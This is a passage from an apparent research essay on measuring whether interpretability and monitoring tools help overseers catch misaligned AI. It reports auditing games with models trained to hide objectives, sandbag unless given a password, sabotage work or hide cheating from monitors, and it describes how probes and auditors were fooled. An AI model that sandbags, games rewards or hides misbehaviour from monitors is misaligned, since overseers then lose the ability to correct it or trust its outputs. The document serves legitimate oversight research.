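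An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. Google could tell that it hadn't because it also had evidence from the solutions themselves. In this case, specifying in advance what to look for was a mistake in training, but it was necessary for measuring the result.

Training on mutual information alone avoids this mistake, because it doesn't penalise any particular admission or give the model a particular monitor to fool. But specifying a danger in advance doesn't always lead a model to hide it. Anwar and colleagues' best-case reward depended on a definition of cheating, and it worked well because it rewarded correct verdicts, including correct accusations. Google instead penalised the model for mentioning cheating. Rewarding correct verdicts requires reliable labels, however, and according to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, earlier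 attempts achieved only limited and inconsistent gains.

### Naming the danger later

Mutual information lets an overseer put off naming a danger, though not indefinitely. The score doesn't depend on a definition of cheating, and the training in *Monitorability Is Trainable* used none. The earlier experiments on coding, mathematics and Lean did use one in training, because they gave the bonus only to attempts that the monitor judged honest. Both groups of researchers had to name the dangers when they measured the results, so that they could count the monitors' mistakes. Lindley's division between inference and decision allows a similar delay, and the new results suggest that the delay can work for training a model's reasoning, at least when the danger shows up in the output and something stops the model from changing what its words mean.

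The case for using the same score to measure understanding is much weaker. If a model cheats in the same way on every attempt at a task and always admits it, its score is zero, because anyone who knew what the model does with that prompt could predict the output without the reasoning. If a second model cheats at random half the time and always says whether it did, its score is one bit. A real overseer, who doesn't know in advance what either model will do, could learn about the cheating equally well from both models' reasoning.

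Researchers could correct for this by comparing each model's reasoning with what the overseer knows instead of with the prompt. They would then be measuring usable information and would need to specify a question for the overseer to answer.

The experiments also don't fully test the argument from unlisted dangers. The researchers knew about the cheating, the concealed defects and the harmful requests before they began, and chose tasks where those problems would occur. In a stricter test, one team would train the model, and a second team would choose a danger the first had never considered and see whether monitors could find it in the model's reasoning.

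## Whether better-informed people catch more misalignment

Even when a model's reasoning contains evidence of misalignment, an overseer has to find it, interpret it correctly and act on it. Learning more can't make an ideal overseer's decisions worse. Many evaluations of explanations similarly assume that real people make better decisions about a system when they know more about it or can predict it better. Experiments on people and AI agents support this assumption only some of the time.

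### Explanations and ordinary decisions

Much of the evidence on people comes from ordinary decisions with known answers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies gave people an explanation, which did not significantly improve their decisions. Guo and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis for its finding that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

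Being able to predict a system doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) had some people predict an AI's answers from its explanations and others make real decisions with its help. Results on the first task did not predict results on the second. People's trust in the AI and their preference for one explanation over another also did not predict how well they did.

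An average across hundreds of results can hide cases where explanations do help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses two earlier studies with very different outcomes. People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive in one study, and whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative in the other.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | +0.10 |
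| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews as examples | +0.08 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +0.07 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |

The researchers attribute the difference to how well people could already do each task. Without explanations, people were poor at spotting deception, and their judgements captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. The examples and the real highlights supplied between 26% and 39% of the value that those judgements lacked. In the sentiment task, the explanations contained very little that people weren't already using. A pilot study without explanations would have shown this in advance.

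I find this convincing for the sentiment task, but the random highlights fit it less well. Ten random words give no extra information about deception to someone who already has the whole review, yet they came with most of the gain seen with real highlights. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully, or makes them more willing to follow the AI. Whatever the reason, we can't credit the whole improvement to information in the explanations.

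Guo and colleagues tested the role of new information more directly, in an experiment with crowdsourced workers. People improved more when the AI model's predictions contained more of the information missing from their own judgements. The researchers also adapted SHAP, a method that shows how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction. Their version shows how much each feature contributed to the prediction's value beyond what people's own decisions already captured. Showing people both explanations reduced errors more than showing them ordinary SHAP alone. So relevant information can help people if it is new to them, at least on tasks where researchers have the right answers and can work out what people are missing.

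### An audit with a simulated overseer

*Explanations are a Means to an End* also includes an audit, in which the overseer had to tell whether a model had been exposed to toxic comments in training. The researchers trained one small language model on toxic comments from a public data set and another on non-toxic comments from the same set. For each test comment, they chose one model at random and had it continue the text. An SAE with 8,192 features then picked out patterns in the comment, and the overseer saw written descriptions of the one to five most important features, along with the comment and its continuation.

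A language model, Qwen3-14B, served as the overseer, and no human took part. The model answered "yes" or "no" for each case. It had also written the feature descriptions.

| Features shown | Change in the simulated overseer's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

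For an ideal reasoner, the value of the explanations rose with each feature up to the third, then levelled off with about 4% of the available value still missing. The simulated overseer gained far less, and kept improving slightly with a fourth and fifth feature that an ideal reasoner wouldn't have needed. The researchers conclude that the overseer was failing to extract information the explanations already contained, and suggest training as one remedy.

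The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen. The ideal reasoner's probabilities came from labelled data showing which features went with which model, while Qwen had no examples to learn from. Qwen also had to judge whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which isn't quite the same as judging what the model's training data contained. And only the instructions with features described Qwen as a security analyst, so even the small gains may not come entirely from the features.

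Another problem is that the benchmark has only two models to tell apart, so any feature that distinguishes this pair counts as information about toxic training, even if it would be useless for judging a third model. The audit is a good demonstration of how to calculate the three values of an explanation, but it is weak evidence about how much SAEs would help a human auditor.

### Searching for a planted objective

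An auditing game is closer to the problem overseers worry about. One team gives a model a hidden objective or behaviour, and other people or AI agents try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the objective, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. This suggests that access matters, but one failure isn't enough to tell whether the weights, the training data or both made the difference.

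People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so more recent work often uses AI agents as auditors. An agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models in parallel. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, to compare auditing tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Further training made the models less likely to confess.

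The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside a chat, with a helper model | 58.0% |
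| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the auditor the results. It had no access to the target that the auditor lacked, so the auditor could have found anything it uncovered. Yet it raised the success rate by about 17 to 23 percentage points. For these methods, the auditor's skill in asking questions made more difference than its access to the target.

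The five tools that read or adjust the model's internal activity helped only with some targets. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same weaker training. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. An ideal auditor would have ignored an unhelpful tool, so the reduction must come from how this auditor used them.

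The internal tools did sometimes raise the auditor's success rate. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when it discussed specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it saw SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Two of the prompting methods with a helper succeeded 15 times.

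Whether an auditor finds a bias may depend more on how much the model's own text reveals than on which tool the auditor has. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases in clinical tasks. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its reasoning, the more often an auditor without tools for inspecting the model's internals identified it (correlation 0.79). Some of this correlation may reflect the type of bias, since auditors found racial bias most easily, then gender bias, then age bias.

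The success rates in *AuditBench* also don't account for false alarms. Every target had something to find, and an auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A company that investigates an unknown model can't assume there is anything to find.

### Evidence that auditors had but did not use

*AuditBench* shows several ways an auditor can fail to benefit from a good tool. The auditor could have the target continue plain text, but in two-thirds of its attempts it never did. When it could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

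Other tools distracted the auditor. Summaries of test conversations raised its success with models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, from 17 of 64 attempts to 41. But on models that withhold information to protect animals, the summaries lowered its success from 60 to 37. The auditor questioned the target only about a third as often, and spent half of those attempts checking ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The adjustment for honesty was even worse, because it often made models confess to misalignment they didn't have, which the auditor then followed up.

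The auditor could also have the right clue and not see what it meant. One target cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that worked only for the tests. An SAE showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with it, so a feature that looks conclusive to someone who knows the answer may mean little to an auditor who doesn't.

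Evidence can also get lost between collection and judgement. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release model audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

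The human identified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence in each saboteur. The agent's report and average scores revealed only one. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and summaries for individual transcripts, but it left these flags out of the overall report, and in the averages they were lost among many odd but less serious incidents. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those for "bizarre" behaviour. Condensing thousands of transcripts into a few averages can lose information in this way, as the data processing inequality allows. In this case, a person with limited time did better by reading a small selection of transcripts than by relying on a summary of all of them.

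Treutlein and colleagues note that the benign models were more misaligned than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages less useful. The saboteurs' scores would have stood out against those of a released model. The test also provides little evidence about a saboteur that tries to hide.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team did try to fool the auditors. The red team trained two models to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and trained three benign models to have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A human blue team then spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models, using transcripts, responses to different prompts and probes of the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing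 one sandbagging model and flagging all three benign ones.

An overseer who rejected all five models without an audit would have raised the same three false alarms but caught both sandbaggers. So following the blue team's verdicts could not have been the best policy, however bad each kind of mistake was.

This was partly due to a lack of information. One of the red team's tricks was to train a model to imitate a weaker model's answers, which left little sign of sandbagging in the transcripts. But the probes did provide useful evidence, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. They also gave false alarms on models with distracting habits. The team had trouble interpreting the results and deciding what score should count as suspicious, and it didn't have enough evidence to know when to trust the probes.

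In a second phase, the blue team spent another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It got two of the five right and caught the sandbagger it had missed before. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test brought out every sandbagger's full ability. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for now to remove any sandbagging. A developer who applies it to every model has little need to know which ones were sandbagging. They warn, though, that models with a password may be easier to fix than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

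### When the tool reads the wrong thing

Sometimes a tool doesn't provide the information an auditor needs, so using it better wouldn't help. To test for this, researchers have to know exactly what there is to find. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to answer "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of ten facts in the prompt. In one scenario, a model might decide whether to violate a safety policy based on how closely people were watching it, whether logging was on and how risky the request was.

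Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and others had no training in explaining themselves. An auditing system built from two language models received ten of a model's answers and at most one other source of information, then predicted that model's answers to new prompts. The table shows how often it was right.

| Extra information | Truthful models | Models not trained to explain | Misleading models |
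|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it was truthful. When it wasn't, the only tools that reliably helped were those that trace how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer, and relevance patching was the best of these. SAEs and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of a model's computation, gave no reliable benefit.

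To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that several tools gave to each fact. With relevance patching, about 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the fact was part of the hidden rule. With SAE features and the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words, the figure was at most about 2%. The scores from these two tools contained plenty of information about the prompt, but hardly any of it was about the rule. For example, nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored.

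Even relevant information didn't always improve predictions much. For the most complicated rules, relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the right facts from 34% to 57%, but the accuracy of its predictions on new prompts rose only from 57% to 61%. The auditor usually still didn't identify the exact cut-offs.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that mutual information limits how much a tool can help an ideal auditor, as it does for a monitor reading a chain of thought. But a real auditor may gain less than the limit allows, so the failure of SAEs here doesn't prove that they contained no useful information.

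All of these models learned their behaviour from narrow training, so the results may overstate how well the tools work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes a network's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditing agents that had the tool outperformed those that didn't, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

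The same tool gave no benefit on behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour, mostly in responses to real users' prompts, and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

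The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes Opus could use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions, and neither did replacing Opus with other companies' models. The tools changed its answers, but misleading or incomplete results cancelled out the benefits.

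Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up inside the model as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to notice. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name. An auditor can read the prompt but doesn't know which part of it causes the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions stated this causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the model's behaviour.

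Nobody knows which of these a real hidden objective would resemble. It might persist across many prompts, like a planted motivation, but arise gradually from ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues were also limited to studying behaviour that changes clearly when someone edits the prompt. They see their result mainly as a bad sign for harder cases, such as working out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

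### Whether interpretability can find deceptive AI

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI. He had once believed that looking inside a model was the reliable way to catch deception, because a deceptive model can tell people whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal activity seems much harder. He came to think that people who reason this way take the flaws of behavioural tests seriously but ignore equally deep flaws in interpretability.

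Nanda's reasons mostly concern what interpretability tools miss. The tools make errors and overlook features, and researchers have no independent record of a model's computation to check them against. Much of that computation may consist of messy special cases. Most importantly, someone who finds no sign of deception can't easily show that they haven't overlooked it. A capable model might even learn to organise its internal activity in ways that particular tools can't read. Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he didn't expect behavioural tests to provide that either. He recommended combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability.

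Nanda was more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. The specific detector in the invented example is similar, since a flag proves misalignment but the absence of a flag is only mildly reassuring, so it was worth nothing to the overseer who faced a loss of 500. If Nanda is right, interpretability will be least useful when the stakes are high enough that an overseer needs reassurance before releasing a model.

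Some later evidence favours the view he was criticising. In the sandbagging game, behavioural methods failed against models trained to imitate a weaker model, while probes detected deception in one of the sandbaggers. Anthropic also argues that tools such as natural language autoencoders suit audits because they can reveal information that a model has but leaves out of its output. But the red team was able to confuse the probes too, using a technique as simple as double negatives.

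Other evidence suggests that even Nanda's more modest hopes were too high. He argued that an extra signal adds value, even if it misses a lot, as long as its mistakes differ from those of other methods. That can be true for an ideal overseer, but in *AuditBench* several tools made a real auditor perform worse. He also expected interpretability to be good at suggesting surprising explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers could then check in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested such an explanation, and in each one Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

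Nanda made an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, whose effects he didn't feel able to predict. The first small attempts at automated improvement have not produced a breakthrough. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code work for about 25 hours on a better auditor for their hidden rules. It ran 78 experiments but improved accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching. Karvonen and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better ways of using their three tools, but it found none. These short runs barely test Nanda's exception, because he had in mind thousands of years of expert work.

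## How an interpretability evaluation could measure decision value

To find out whether an interpretability tool has improved an audit, researchers need a score that rises when the overseer's decisions get better. Most published scores instead measure how well the tool describes a network.

### What evaluations report now

In their survey, Barez and colleagues complain that different methods use incompatible measures, which makes progress hard to judge. Researchers usually score SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct a network's activity. One version, loss recovery, replaces the real activity with the reconstruction and checks how much of the model's performance survives:

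loss recovery = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L is the model's average prediction loss, and "ablated" means the researchers have blanked out the activity. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with the activity blanked out, and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 90%.

Faithfulness is the usual standard for methods that trace a behaviour to particular components. Researchers disable those components to see whether the behaviour weakens, or disable everything else to see whether it survives. According to the survey, such a set of components typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. An overseer might reasonably worry about the rest, because it could include a dangerous exception.

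Some newer benchmarks add practical tasks. SAEBench, for example, combines reconstruction scores with tasks such as removing gender bias from a model. For explanations meant for people, the survey proposes two formulas:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

debugging utility = P(error fixed | explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

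In one task, people predict what a model will do on new inputs. In another, they try to repair its mistakes. The survey also recommends asking people to identify the cause of an error and recording their accuracy and the time they take.

Both formulas clearly improve on reconstruction error because they compare people with and without the explanation. But explanation utility counts every prediction equally. If a model behaves normally on 99% of inputs, an explanation could score well by helping people predict the normal behavior, even if it doesn't help them predict the harmful 1%. Debugging utility is closer to an overseer's work, but it starts with a known error, and an overseer's main problem is often finding out whether there is one. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds for success in their framework may be arbitrary. Evaluators can base a threshold on a specific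 decision by working out how much improvement would be worth having.

### From a decision to a set of test models

To measure decision value, researchers would first write down the available actions and what makes each one right. If a company wants to know whether an SAE-based tool helps its auditors, the actions might be deploying a model or holding it back. These actions affect what the researchers ask the auditors to do. *Explanations are a Means to an End* gives an example in which an auditor must name the bias in a model's training data and scores 1 for the right name. But a company that would hold a model back for either of two biases doesn't need to know which one it has, at least until it tries to fix the model.

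Next, the researchers need some test models they know are misaligned and some they know are aligned. Without the aligned models, they can't measure how often a tool raises false alarms. They also have to check that the training worked as intended. A planted aim might never affect what a model does, and a supposedly aligned model might have faults that nobody planted.

They then fix a range of losses and a base rate, the share of real models they expect to be misaligned. In the invented example the base rate is 1%, so a realistic test set would need thousands of models to include a few dozen misaligned ones. They can use fewer models if they make half of them misaligned and correct for this afterwards. Medical researchers need the same kind of correction in case-control studies, where they choose how many patients with and without a disease to recruit. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson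 and Zumbrunn, 2011) shows that a few changes to the calculation are enough to estimate a test's value from such studies.

Auditors may notice that half the test models are misaligned and become more suspicious than they would be at work. To correct for this, researchers can tell them the proportion and ask for a probability instead of a verdict. An auditor who is 90% sure that a test model is misaligned gives odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real models are misaligned, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. When the loss from deploying a misaligned model is 50, the company should hold back any model whose probability of being misaligned is above about 2%, which corresponds to 66% in the test. The researchers can also use the probabilities to work out what the auditors would have done at other losses, without repeating the study.

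### The overseer with and without the tool

The auditors first do the task without the tool, to set a baseline. The researchers then estimate how well an ideal reader would do with all the evidence, including the tool's output. If the baseline is already close to that estimate, the researchers should find a harder task.

If there is room for improvement, the researchers assign the tool to audits at random. Otherwise the best auditors might choose it, or people might use it only on the hardest models. The analysis should also allow for differences between auditors and for the order of the audits, since people improve with practice. Suppose the results are as follows, with value calculated as before for a base rate of 1% and a loss of 50.

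| | Misaligned models flagged | Aligned models flagged | Value | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors without the tool | 60% | 10% | 0.20 | 8 |
| Auditors with the tool | 80% | 12% | 0.28 | 10 |
| Ideal reader of the same evidence | 95% | 3% | 0.45 | not applicable |

The tool adds 0.08, about a third of the 0.24 gap between the unaided auditors and the ideal reader. It also raises accuracy on the test set from 75% to 84%. Those percentages would be the same whatever the stakes. But if the loss were 10 and the auditors gave the same verdicts, the extra false alarms would cancel almost all the benefit of the extra catches. Following either group's verdicts would then be slightly worse than deploying every model.

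The auditors with the tool also spent two more hours on each model. They might have done just as well by spending those hours talking to the model, so a fair study would give another group ten hours and no tool. A further group could receive the tool's output for a different model, to test whether even output about the wrong model helps, as random highlights did in the hotel review study.

### Plotting value against the loss

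The example uses a single loss of 50, but a real company will have only a rough idea of the figure. Doctors have a similar problem because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary procedure. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) addresses this by plotting a test's value across the range of reasonable preferences.

The method uses the threshold probability p_t, the lowest risk at which someone would intervene. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define net benefit as

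net benefit = true positives − false positives × p_t / (1 − p_t)

where both kinds of positive are shares of everyone tested. In their example, 10% of men with a raised result on a blood test have an aggressive prostate cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, so each unnecessary biopsy counts as a ninth of a cancer found. The test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03. This is as good as finding three cancers for every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies at all. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of zero at this threshold, the same as biopsying none.

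For an overseer, the intervention is holding a model back, and each false alarm counts as 1 divided by the loss. The table gives the points for drawing the curves of the two detectors in the invented example. Net benefits are per 1,000 models, of which 10 are misaligned, so the maximum is 10. Deploying every model always has a net benefit of zero.

| Loss | Threshold | Hold back every model | Sensitive detector | Specific detector |
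|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | −188 | −0.90 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 9.1% | −89 | 4.05 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 2.0% | −9.80 | 8.01 | 5.00 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5.05 | 8.75 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.01 | 8.95 | 5.00 |

The plot's horizontal axis shows the loss on a logarithmic scale. The specific detector is a flat line at 5. The sensitive detector's curve starts below zero, crosses the specific detector's line at a loss of about 12.4 and levels off near 9. The line for holding back every model rises steeply from far below, crossing the specific detector's line at a loss of 198 and the sensitive detector's curve at about 940. An overseer can find their range of losses on the plot and use whichever option is highest there.

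The negative figure at a loss of 5 means that acting on every flag would be worse than ignoring the detector. At a loss of 200, the specific detector catches half of the misaligned models and never raises a false alarm, but holding back every model is still slightly better. The plot should therefore include the default options, because a test that looks impressive on its own can be worse than using no test.

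The plot can also cover uncertainty about the base rate. The best decision depends on the loss multiplied by the odds of misalignment, so a loss of 500 with a base rate of 0.1% leads to almost the same decisions as a loss of 50 with a base rate of 1%. If the horizontal axis shows this product, an overseer who is unsure of both numbers needs only one plot.

No single measure of accuracy can replace the curve. The popular Youden index adds the share of misaligned models flagged to the share of aligned models cleared and subtracts 1. It is 0.85 for the sensitive detector and 0.50 for the specific one, while the share of correct verdicts is higher for the specific detector. Neither ranking changes with the loss. Rousson and Zumbrunn showed the problem using a model that predicted deaths from heart disease. Flagging everyone with a risk above 30.6% gave the best Youden index, but as the threshold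 moved away from that figure, the net benefit of this rule soon fell below that of treating everyone or no one.

The same plot can include the cost of the audit. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If a company with a loss of 50 would audit at most 500 models to find one misaligned model, each audit costs 1/500 of the value of finding one, so auditing 1,000 models subtracts 2 from each detector's score. The sensitive detector's score falls from about 8 to 6, and the specific detector's from 5 to 3.

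Some people will object that nobody can say what loss is reasonable for a dangerous AI system. Vickers and colleagues answer the same objection in medicine by arguing that someone with no threshold couldn't use the test anyway. If a patient has a 40% risk of cancer and nobody can say whether that is high or low, the figure doesn't help anyone decide on a biopsy.

### How many test cases are enough

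The ceiling is the hardest part of this procedure to estimate. If 200 test models produce 200 different reports, an ideal reader fitted to those reports can match each one to its answer, which makes it look perfect even though it is useless on a new model. To avoid this, *Explanations are a Means to an End* groups similar signals together, learns from part of the data what each group implies, and checks the results on the rest. It accepts a grouping only if performance on the two parts differs by less than 0.01, then chooses the accepted grouping with the highest expected utility.

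Grouping discards detail, so a person who reads the original reports might score above the supposed ceiling. The paper recommends giving people the grouped signals too, but that would be awkward in an audit, where the details of a transcript can matter. It may be better to show auditors the original transcripts and treat any score above the ceiling as a sign that the ceiling is too low.

Showing that a detector rarely fails takes many test cases. A detector that misses 1% of misaligned models has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So if it misses none in 300 cases, we can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 1%.

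Whether that is good enough depends on the loss. Suppose the base rate is 1% and the detector never raises false alarms. With a miss rate of 1%, about one misaligned model would pass for every 9,900 aligned ones, so an overseer could rely on a pass for losses up to about 9,900. If the detector were tested on only 30 cases and missed none, the miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, and the limit would fall to about 1,000.

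This calculation also assumes the cases are independent, and 300 models with the same planted behaviour wouldn't be. AuditBench, for instance, has 56 models but only 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Even if an auditor found all 14, and those 14 were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, the auditor might still miss as many as 19% of all kinds.

Estimating the false alarm rate also requires a large sample. If a tool flags 5 of 100 aligned models, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11.3%. If the tool catches 90% of misaligned models, the base rate is 1%, and the loss is 10, its value could then be between 0.07 and −0.02.

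Vickers and colleagues argue that confidence intervals matter less for decisions than many researchers think. Someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This advice is sensible for choosing between two audit tools of similar cost, but riskier when a company wants to rely on a test that has never missed anything, because the observed miss rate of zero is almost certainly too low. An overseer who began with no idea of the miss rate should estimate it at about 1 in 300 after 300 successes and no misses.

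### How many bits a sample can show

Mutual information has the same problem with rich signals. If every report in a sample is different, each one appears to identify its model's condition completely. Some estimators avoid this by making assumptions about the data. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2022) fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to pairs of values and repeats the fit on resampled data to get error bars. With 200 samples, this method closely matched the known mutual information for three kinds of artificial data, while a popular neural network estimator gave much more variable results. But the data were pairs of numbers, which are far simpler than pages of text.

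A contrastive estimate that compares K samples, like the score Anwar and colleagues used for training, can't exceed log₂ K bits on average. They compared 16 attempts, so their limit was 4 bits. Reasoning that revealed which of 1,024 equally likely writing styles was used would carry 10 bits but score just under 4. If there were only 16 such styles, the reasoning would carry 4 bits and score about 3.2, because some of the other attempts would share the same style by chance. The estimate would rank the two cases correctly but shrink a 6-bit difference to less than 1 bit.

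Better estimators can't fully solve this. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that gives a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the data are like. They proved that, for samples of 50 or more, the bound will be at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. With 1,000 samples that is about 27 bits. To show that a signal carries 200 bits, researchers would need around 10²⁹ samples.

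The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. A thousand draws from ten million equally likely outcomes will usually contain no repeats, so they look like draws from an unlimited number of outcomes. A cautious estimate has to be based on the smaller number, and ten million outcomes can carry only about 23 bits. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This gave more realistic results for large amounts of information, but the result could be too high or too low.

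These limits are serious when researchers want to measure everything an explanation reveals about a model, but they matter much less when the only question is whether the model is misaligned, because the answer carries at most one bit. If the auditor gives a yes-or-no verdict, researchers need to estimate only how often the auditor misses misaligned models and how often it flags aligned ones. They can calculate both mutual information and decision value from those two rates and the base rate of misalignment, so neither measure has much of a statistical advantage.

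### Planted and natural misalignment

More test cases won't help if the test models are unlike the ones the overseer is worried about. The previous experiments give some reason for concern, since a tool that did well on a planted motivation didn't help with behaviour that nobody had planted.

How much this matters depends on how the overseer uses the result. Suppose the sensitive detector catches 90% of planted misalignment but fewer natural cases, and flags 5% of aligned models. At a loss of 50, the overseer would otherwise deploy every model, so the detector is worth using if it catches more than about 10% of natural cases. At a loss of 500, the overseer would otherwise hold every model back and would use the detector to choose which ones to deploy, so it must catch more than about 81% of natural cases to be worth using. A company can therefore justify adding a tool as an extra alarm on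 fairly weak evidence from planted models, but it needs much better evidence before deploying a model on the grounds that the tool found nothing.

Researchers can make the test more realistic by including misbehaviour that arises during training. In the Lean experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the model learned to cheat without being trained on examples of cheating, and the researchers could identify the cheating because they knew about the flaw in the reward. Models like this are still small and their faults are narrow, but researchers could use them to test a tool developed on planted behaviour. A large drop in performance would be a strong warning against trusting the tool on real models.

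The aligned models also need to be realistic. If they are unusually well behaved, the tool will seem to raise fewer false alarms than it would in real use. If they have odd habits that real models lack, as in the sandbagging game, it may seem to raise more.

### What bits add when a tool fails

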